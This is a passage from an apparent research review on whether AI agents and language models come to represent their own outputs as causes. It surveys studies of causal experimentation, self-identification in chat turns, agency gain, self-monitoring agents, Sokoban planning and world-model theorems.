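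The experiments are easy to imitate because they follow the same sequence on every system. An agent that repeats them on a new system gets the information it needs to work out how that system behaves, and can then, in principle, choose the right actions for the goal. This doesn't guarantee that a trained network will succeed, but it shows that passive training need not prevent success, as long as the agent can intervene later. Self-delusion isn't a problem here because the expert acts on results that the learner can also see.

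To test the argument, Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer-based agent to predict an expert's recorded actions on systems of five variables, A to E. Every episode had a new causal structure. The expert had five steps for experiments, each of which set one variable to 4 or −4, and was then cued to make a particular variable as large as possible. Training covered 1,277 structures, and D did not influence E in any of them, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E, which the agent could learn only by experimenting.

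The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched four simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had given the goal variable its highest value, or changing the variable most correlated with the goal. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations absent from training.

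The agent performed much worse when the researchers replaced the experiments with passive observation in both training and testing. It also did worse with less variety in its training data. When trained on 428 causal structures instead of 1,277, it handled new ones less well, and with 195 it did poorly. Lack of variety might help explain an earlier failure described in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), in which agents trained by imitation learned the causal structures they had seen but could not handle new ones.

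### What explanations add

In a harder task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent was rewarded for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could first experiment with a wand that changed an object's features. Agents learned this task much better when they were also trained to predict written explanations, for instance that the correct feature was shape and the chosen object was the only square one.

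Explanations helped even when the data could not show which rule was correct. In one version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so three rules fitted the record equally well. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose objects by shape when the researchers later separated the features. The agents' knowledge came from whoever wrote the explanations, and a wrong explanation would presumably have influenced their choices just as much. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, which can absorb causal regularities from scientific text because the people who wrote the text understood those regularities.

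Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained four example games in which the correct feature was always one of the same two, but in the test game it was the third. For both the experiments and the final choice, the researchers used the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Chinchilla could identify the right object, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

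This is better evidence that a base model can use the results of an experiment than that it can design one. The examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order, so Chinchilla could copy the sequence. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, Chinchilla did much worse with texture as the new feature, because none of those examples tested texture. The researchers also selected the best of ten prompts for each condition, though they used separate games for the selection.

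Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies than models that learn only passively. Their experiments used small causal systems without loops, and the agents had few actions to choose from.

### A causal model inside a predictor

A network's good choices don't show what it represents. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, looked inside a transformer they had trained only to predict text about 59,049 invented systems, each with four variables. Some strings were reports of what happened after up to two interventions. Others were answers to counterfactual questions, such as what value V3 would have had if someone had set V1 to −2. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text contained only reports.

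The network could still answer counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems. Its average error was 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the average answer. It had evidently combined the structure it learned from the reports with an inference method it learned from other systems. Linear probes could recover many of the links between variables from the network's activations. In one example, the researchers changed the activations until a probe detected a new link from V1 to V2, and the network's answers changed as that link would require.

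This does well on the three tests for a representation from the opening section. Probes could read the causal model, and changing it changed the output. The prompt identified each system only by an arbitrary code, so the structure had to come from what the network learned in training. But the causal model describes how V1 affects V2, and no part of it represents the network itself.

Records of interventions don't always have this effect, especially when ordinary observations accompany them. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small transformers to predict the result of setting a variable X. In the test systems, a hidden factor made another variable, Y, tend to be low when X was high, although raising X raised Y. Xun trained separate networks with different records in the context and tested each on the same 50 systems.

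| Records in the context | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Xun then took a network trained on both observations and interventions and deleted the observations from its context. The network got the direction right in seven of nine systems, so it could use interventions, but the observations had been overriding them. Human text constantly mixes observations with interventions.

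Pietsch (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Words as Difference Makers* that predictive training resembles the experimental method because text from many contexts shows which circumstances make a difference to what follows. But varied contexts would not help with the music example if owners everywhere turned the music on when their restaurants filled up. Arpit found that transformers failed to rely only on causally relevant tokens, and attributes the failure to limits of ordinary next-token training that neither more data nor a larger network removes.

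### Current models as experimenters

Recent studies test whether language models can choose useful experiments themselves. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 commercial models a budget for observations and experiments and asked them to find the direct causes of an outcome. The variables had random names so that the models could not rely on reciting causal facts they had read. *CausaLab* (2026) calls the worry that models do this the "causal parrot" concern.

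Finding a direct cause usually requires a controlled experiment, which changes one variable and holds the others fixed. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With results from uncontrolled experiments, it did so in 9. When the model chose its own experiments, it rarely ran controlled ones. It ran none in 15 cases where the researchers showed it the causal structure and asked it only to measure the strength of each effect. Across all the models, the researchers traced 94.5% of errors to gathering the wrong evidence rather than misreading it.

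GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time on one set of problems. A written five-step procedure got three other models to run such experiments, but they succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. All of these models have presumably read many descriptions of controlled experiments. Lampinen's agent may have had an easier time because it had only seen experts who experimented before they acted, whereas most people in a text corpus do not experiment first.

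*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler game in which the player tests combinations of four objects to find which ones turn on a machine. When the machine needed two objects together, GPT-5 worked out both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 games, and o4-mini did so in 6. Among people, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and results and 12% of those who proposed tests but then saw the results of another player's tests.

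Those comparisons distinguish between learning from one's own interventions and learning from someone else's, but Samiei and colleagues ran the language models only in the condition where the models chose their own tests. All of these models were post-trained, as were the two in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these studies gives the same task to a base model and its post-trained version, so they can't show how much of the ability comes from training to predict text.

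### From an experimenter to oneself

A network that represents how an experimenter's actions change a system has a general model of influence. It would have a causal self-model if it also represented its own output as taking the role of the experimenter's actions.

The experiments on passive learning don't require that step. In Lampinen's five-variable task, each intervention appears in a fixed place in the agent's input, which holds the expert's action in training and the agent's own action in the test. The agent can correctly draw the same conclusion both times, because setting D to 4 has the same effect whoever does it. The networks in the other two studies received interventions marked with an explicit "do" and never acted. Chinchilla did choose actions, but it was continuing a story that began "I transform object", and the "I" could have referred to any narrator.

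Text alone may not show which words are the model's own. *Position* (2025) argues that when a language-model agent consists only of text, it is hard to distinguish the agent from the underlying model, the user's prompts or the environment that the text describes.

Chat formatting is part of the answer because it marks whose turn it is. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues placed identical messages in the Assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system's instructions. In 13 of 25 open chat models, the activations distinguished the Assistant's message from the other two. Seven of these 13 models could also say that the message was theirs, and no model without this distinction could do so.

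Li and colleagues then used a game in which a message announces that whoever wrote it will choose a secret number. The model should tell the user to guess if the message is in the Assistant's turn, and make a guess itself if it is in the user's turn. In the models that could play the game, editing the internal mark without changing the text shifted them towards the other role. These models therefore combine a general understanding of the game with a representation of which role is theirs. But the mark follows the turn label rather than the actual author, so the models also treated text that the researchers had written in the Assistant's turn as their own. The game also doesn't test whether the models represent what their words will cause.

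The closest test of causation resembles the security camera thought experiment. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that process both images and text. Each model controlled a body in a simulated room and saw through its eyes, but couldn't see the body's colour directly. The room contained a mirror and up to six other bodies. The model was supposed to work out which reflection moved when it did, then go to the cube that matched its own colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right cube 71% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 67%, and the other five models 38% or less.

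These scores probably overstate how well the models identified themselves by their movements. Bodies could share a colour, so a model could pick the wrong reflection and still choose the right cube. Even in a room with no mirror, where the models couldn't see their own colour, Claude chose correctly 52% of the time and Gemini 38%. A false statement in the prompt also easily misled Claude. In a room with a mirror and no other bodies, it succeeded 91% of the time, but only 14% when the prompt gave the wrong colour, even though it looked in the mirror every time.

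No experiment here shows a network trained only on prediction treating its own output as a cause. The game with the prize and the frog could be used to test for this. Suppose a network trains on games in which half the players are experts who know where the prize is and half are guessing, with nothing to show which are which. After an unknown player opens a box, the network should predict a prize with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%. Researchers could then have the network choose a box and predict whether it holds the prize before seeing inside. If the network treated its own choice like any other player's, it would again predict 75%. If it predicted 50% on its first choice, it would have recognised, without any practice, that it was the player and was guessing.

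## How systems trained by acting represent their influence

A system trained by acting sees the results of its own choices, which a network that learns from records of other people's games never does. The system's outputs change its later inputs, so some of what it has to predict results from its own actions. It can predict that part if it keeps track of those actions, but otherwise that part looks like noise.

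Animals also have to distinguish the effects of their own actions from other changes. When someone looks across a room, the image of the room sweeps across the retina, yet the room seems to stay still. On the standard account, the brain keeps a copy of the command it sends to the eye muscles, called an efference copy, and uses it to predict how the image will move. A comparator then checks the prediction against the signal from the eyes. The brain treats movement that matches the prediction as self-caused and attributes any other movement to the world. Pressing gently on the side of an open eye shifts the image without the usual command, so the room seems to jump. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) cites research linking disrupted efference copies to the disturbed sense of agency in schizophrenia.

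A language model gets something like an efference copy when it reads back the tokens it has produced, but those tokens look the same as tokens written by anyone else.

### What it is worth to know one's own action

Ye, an independent researcher, proposes a measure called agency gain. It compares two otherwise identical predictors, only one of which knows what the system did:

agency gain = error without the action − error with the action

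Suppose the chatbot recommends Rosa's on a random half of evenings. Rosa's has 60 diners on those evenings and 20 on the others. A predictor with access to the chatbot's choice forecasts the right number every evening. A predictor without access does best by always forecasting 40, which is off by 20 diners every evening. The first has an average squared error of 0 and the second has 400, so the agency gain is 400.

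If the chatbot recommends Rosa's every evening, its influence on each evening is just as large, but the agency gain is zero. Both predictors forecast 60, and the second can treat the crowd as a fixed feature of Rosa's. The gain is also zero if the chatbot recommends Rosa's only when it rains and both predictors are given the weather. Agency gain therefore measures how much information the action adds to what a predictor already has.

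Ye measured agency gain in the small recurrent network from the opening section. One predictor read only the network's state, and a second also received the action. Over five runs, adding the action reduced prediction error by 84% on average. When Ye set the second predictor's action input to zero while the real actions continued, its error rose about seventeenfold, which shows that it depended on this input.

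Ye also tried using gradient descent to train the network's actions directly for higher agency gain. The actions settled at a nearly constant value and the gain disappeared, as it does when the chatbot recommends Rosa's every evening. Ye succeeded with a different rule, which considered four possible actions at each step and took the one on which the two predictors disagreed most.

These measurements show that the action is useful information, but not that the network represents itself as acting. Ye supplied the action to one of the predictors, and the recurrent part of the network kept its random initial weights in this experiment.

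### Using an action without keeping a record of it

Ye also looked for information about the action in the network's own state. In one experiment, the state determined the actions, and Ye then cut the link between the actions and the signal. Prediction accuracy recovered to 74.8% of its earlier level, compared with 57.2% for a control network whose "actions" were noise with matching statistics. Ye interprets the difference as a sign that the first network had implicitly separated its own effects from the rest of the signal.

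The persistence test in the opening section used the same kind of control. Each action affected the signal two steps later, so a network that kept track of its actions could predict the signal better. That gives one reason why, after the extra training signal was gone, only the acting network's state still showed whether it was acting.

The record of the recent past was much poorer. In a separate experiment, the probe mentioned in the opening section found only 12.3% of the cases in which the network had stopped acting within the previous 50 steps. Making the actions 1.5 times as strong raised the figure by only 1.9 percentage points, and a more complex probe found only 1.4% of the cases. Ye uses the term "encoding gap" for the difference between using an action and storing a readable record of it.

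Adding one input helped far more. The new input was a fading trace of the network's activity:

new trace = 0.95 × old trace + 0.05 × size of the current action

Recall rose to 56.5%. Ye compares the trace to proprioception, the sense of one's own body, and concludes that a system needs a dedicated channel to turn implicit knowledge of its actions into an explicit record.

The set-up makes this result less surprising. In the encoding-gap experiment, a random process chose the actions and the network received only the signal, so it had to infer from the signal that an action had occurred. The actions also took effect immediately, so remembering them later didn't help the network predict the signal. The trace, by contrast, nearly gives the network the answer, because it still has 36% of its value twenty steps after an action stops. Even with the trace, the record partly depended on the extra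 training signal, and balanced accuracy fell from 80% to 70% when Ye removed it.

A chatbot is more like the network with the trace, because its earlier replies stay in its context, labeled by speaker. The encoding gap may therefore not occur in language models. Even so, a language model that controls a signal well won't necessarily have a readable record of having controlled it.

Ye's network has fewer than 100,000 parameters and predicts artificial signals. Most of the results come from a single random seed. In related experiments, the network detected another agent's actions in under 3% of cases, and Ye's attempts to extend the work to purposeful movement on a two-dimensional grid failed.

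### Agents that check their own messages

Wu and Xiao (2026) give a stronger example of a comparator in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. They trained pairs of small agents, which began with no language, with reinforcement learning. Each agent had a private state with three possible values, and its partner's correct action depended on that state. The agents could send one token per step for ten steps, with a small penalty for each message. On the next step, each agent received an echo of its own message, which noise sometimes changed.

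The agents learned to respond by speaking again when the echo didn't match what they had tried to send. To find out what this behavior depended on, Wu and Xiao trained more agents with different kinds of feedback. They then altered one token in an agent's feedback and measured how much this raised the agent's chance of speaking on the next step.

| Feedback during training | Own token altered (percentage points) | Partner's token altered (percentage points) |
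|---|---|---|
| Echo of the agent's current message | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| No echo | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| The agent's message from another game | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both agents' messages, unlabelled and in random order | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The agents communicated about equally well in all four conditions, so the differences don't reflect a failure to learn the game. The third row shows that the agents learned to ignore feedback unrelated to their current message. The last row is the most relevant to language models, which also receive their own tokens in the same form as other people's. These agents learned to respond more strongly to changes in their own message than to changes in their partner's, even though no label marked which message was theirs.

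Wu and Xiao also found that the agents checked the echo against the token they had intended to send. A probe could read the intended token from an agent's state with 100% accuracy, but it could read the transmitted token only 74.7% of the time, because noise had changed some tokens. This resembles the experiment in which Claude models disowned the word "bread" unless Lindsey had planted it in their earlier state. Unlike the Claude models, the agents had no human text from which to learn how people talk about accidents and intentions.

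It is less clear that the agents represented what their messages would do. They were more likely to repeat themselves early in the game, when a correction helped the partner most, but they could see which step they were on and may only have learned to repeat messages early. In another version, an agent's private state could change during the game, and after a garbled message the agent sent the token for its new state instead of repeating the old one. This is more flexible than a reflex, but it doesn't require a model of what the partner believes.

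The response was also weak in many pairs. Only three of the ten pairs often sent corrections under ordinary noise, although altering the echo on purpose produced some response in all ten.

### Plans in an agent that pushes boxes

The best evidence that an agent represents the effects of its actions further ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. The network was model-free, meaning its designers had not built in a separate component for predicting what the game would do.

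Bush and colleagues trained small probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square of the board, and from which direction. They also trained probes to predict whether the agent would push a box off each square, and which way. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the activations contained a plan that was not simply visible on the board.

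The plan also developed over time. In some examples the network extended a route forward from a box, in others backward from a target, and it sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving, its plan became more accurate. The agent began to benefit from this extra time at about the point in training when the probes could decode its plans well.

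To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With patterns from untrained probes, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%, though the first varied widely between probes.

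The network therefore has an internal state that represents future effects of its actions and helps bring them about. This goes further than the rhyme experiments, where the planned word was part of the output, because the network has to compute where the agent's moves will leave a box.

It is harder to tell whether the network represents these effects as its own, because nothing else in Sokoban can move a box. "This box will go left" and "I will push this box left" are equivalent predictions there, so the network never needs to distinguish them. It even formed plans for boxes in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent. If a second player also pushed boxes, the distinction would be useful, because the network would have to predict which boxes it would move itself.

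### Whether capable agents must model their influence

Some researchers have tried to prove that agents like this must have a model of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out many different sequences of goals in an environment with finitely many states. The agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and faces rules that don't change. Here a world model means an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action:

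P(next state | current state, action)

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. Someone tells the robot to raise one arm and then push the door 100 times. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot raises its right arm when k is below about 70 and its left arm when k is above that. An observer can therefore learn the probability by trying different values of k, without looking inside the robot.

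Let n be the greatest number of subgoals in a sequence the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, which measures how far its chance of success can fall short of the best possible agent's. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and at most about 0.007 when n = 10,001. Agents that can pursue longer sequences of goals must therefore encode more accurate models.

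Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent does not need such a model if all its goals have to come true on the next step. It can choose the more promising action without estimating how likely that action is to work.

Language models don't fit the original assumptions, because they usually sample their outputs at random and can't see most of the world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to cover both features. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, and the estimates are less precise. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be good at fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem assumed.

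These theorems show that the agent models its influence in one sense, because the probabilities describe what each available action would do. An agent that could reliably achieve long sequences of goals involving restaurants would have to encode how a recommendation changes the crowd at Rosa's. But the agent doesn't have to model itself. The door opens 70% of the time whoever pushes it, and the probabilities don't include a forecast of what the agent will choose. If two hundred other copies of the chatbot are making recommendations, they count as part of the environment.

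The theorems also don't establish that the model exists as a separate representation inside the network. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorems prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, the agent could look up every choice in an enormous table. Adlam and colleagues argue that no realistic agent could store such a table for a complex environment, so some more compact internal model is likely. Their definition of a world model includes the agent's own place in the world, but the theorems don't prove that the agent's model includes this.

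The theorems also don't require the agent to know all the causal relations around it. Suppose a restaurant's state includes whether music is playing and whether the room is full. An agent can learn how its recommendations change this combined state without learning whether the music attracts diners. Richens and colleagues contrast this with Richens and Everitt's 2024 proof that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. To adapt to a broken stereo, for example, the agent would need to know whether the music attracts diners.

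The theorems depend on what an agent can do, not on how it learned to do it. If a prompt could turn a base model into an equally capable agent, the same conclusions would apply. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that training by acting produces a kind of model that predictive training can't.

### Language models after training to act

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo, now several generations old, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. The RLHF models were consistently worse at predicting the next token across nine collections of text, including chat data similar to what they had trained on. Further training on each collection didn't close the gap.

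The RLHF models were much more confident when predicting their own text. Their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models, whether or not those models had written the text. Li and colleagues also sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. For an RLHF model, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in an average of 60% of the replies to a prompt. Many replies contained the same long passages in the same order, with different wording in between. The researchers call these passages anchor spans and suggest that they work as an implicit outline. The base model's replies had no such structure, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make both models' word choices about equally varied.

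Li and colleagues propose that an agent has to keep its own future predictable to carry out a long task, and that this makes it worse at predicting everyone else. The results fit this idea, but they also fit the simpler explanation that training that rewards one style of reply makes replies more alike, whether or not the model represents what it is about to write. Probes could read upcoming tokens more accurately from the RLHF model's activations than from the base model's as each wrote, but the RLHF model's text was easier to predict anyway. The base model's activations were better for predicting the RLHF model's next words than the RLHF model's activations were for predicting the base model's.

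More recently, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) rewarded a post-trained model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-SFT, for predicting an environment's next response to an agent's action, such as what a terminal prints after a command. The training used existing records of agents at work, so the model issued no commands itself. Afterwards, it scored higher on seven tests of its own ability to act. For instance, its success rate on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 33.3% to 39.6%.

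The researchers then picked out the steps in the model's reasoning during these tasks where it predicted what would happen next. These predictions were right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% afterwards. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting an address. Before the training, the model expected setting a delivery route to solve the problem, and it ran out of time. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before looking up any route, so the model added the address to the server's list of recipients, which worked.

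This is the clearest case so far of a language model representing what its own action would cause before taking it. The model predicts the result of a command it might issue, then rejects the command. However, the accuracy figures cover only the steps with an explicit prediction, and the model may have made predictions at different steps before and after training. The prediction also relies on general knowledge, since the mail server would reject the address whoever changed the settings. The model learned this kind of fact from records of existing interactions, much as the agents in the previous section learned from an expert's experiments.

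ECHO, a method the Qwen Team cite, comes closer to a closed loop. During reinforcement learning, a terminal agent also learns to predict the output of its own commands. This roughly doubled its performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Another Qwen Team experiment shows how training in a loop makes behaviour depend on consequences. The team trained one copy of a model with a live search engine and another with a simulated one that left full answers out of its search results. Both copies began by opening about 2.5 full pages per task. With training, the copy using live search came to open about 1.5, and the copy using simulated search about 4. Each copy had adapted to what its searches returned, but it could have done so without representing why opening pages helped.

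### Which differences from base models researchers have measured

The studies that directly compare base models with post-trained ones have found that post-trained models predict other people's text less well, are more confident on their own text, repeat themselves more between replies, and detect planted concepts better. None of these comparisons measures whether a model represents the effects of its words. They also don't isolate the effect of training by acting, because post-training includes other stages, and models can become more confident on their own text after SFT and DPO alone.

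*Qwen-AgentWorld* also measures gains, by comparing two post-trained versions of one model. The comparison shows what practice at predicting an environment adds, but not how well a base model would predict the results of the same commands.

Acting may lead a language model to represent its own outputs as causes, but this has not been shown. Asvin G. and Lindsey expect it to result from post-training, while Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on active inference, expect it to result from tighter feedback. The small agents make it plausible, especially those of Wu and Xiao, which learned to identify their own messages without a label because doing so helped them in the game. Most language-model agents face less pressure to identify their own effects. When an agent works alone in a terminal, almost every change follows from its own commands, so it can predict well without distinguishing its effects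 from anyone else's. Two agents sharing a terminal would have to make that distinction to predict which files will have changed.
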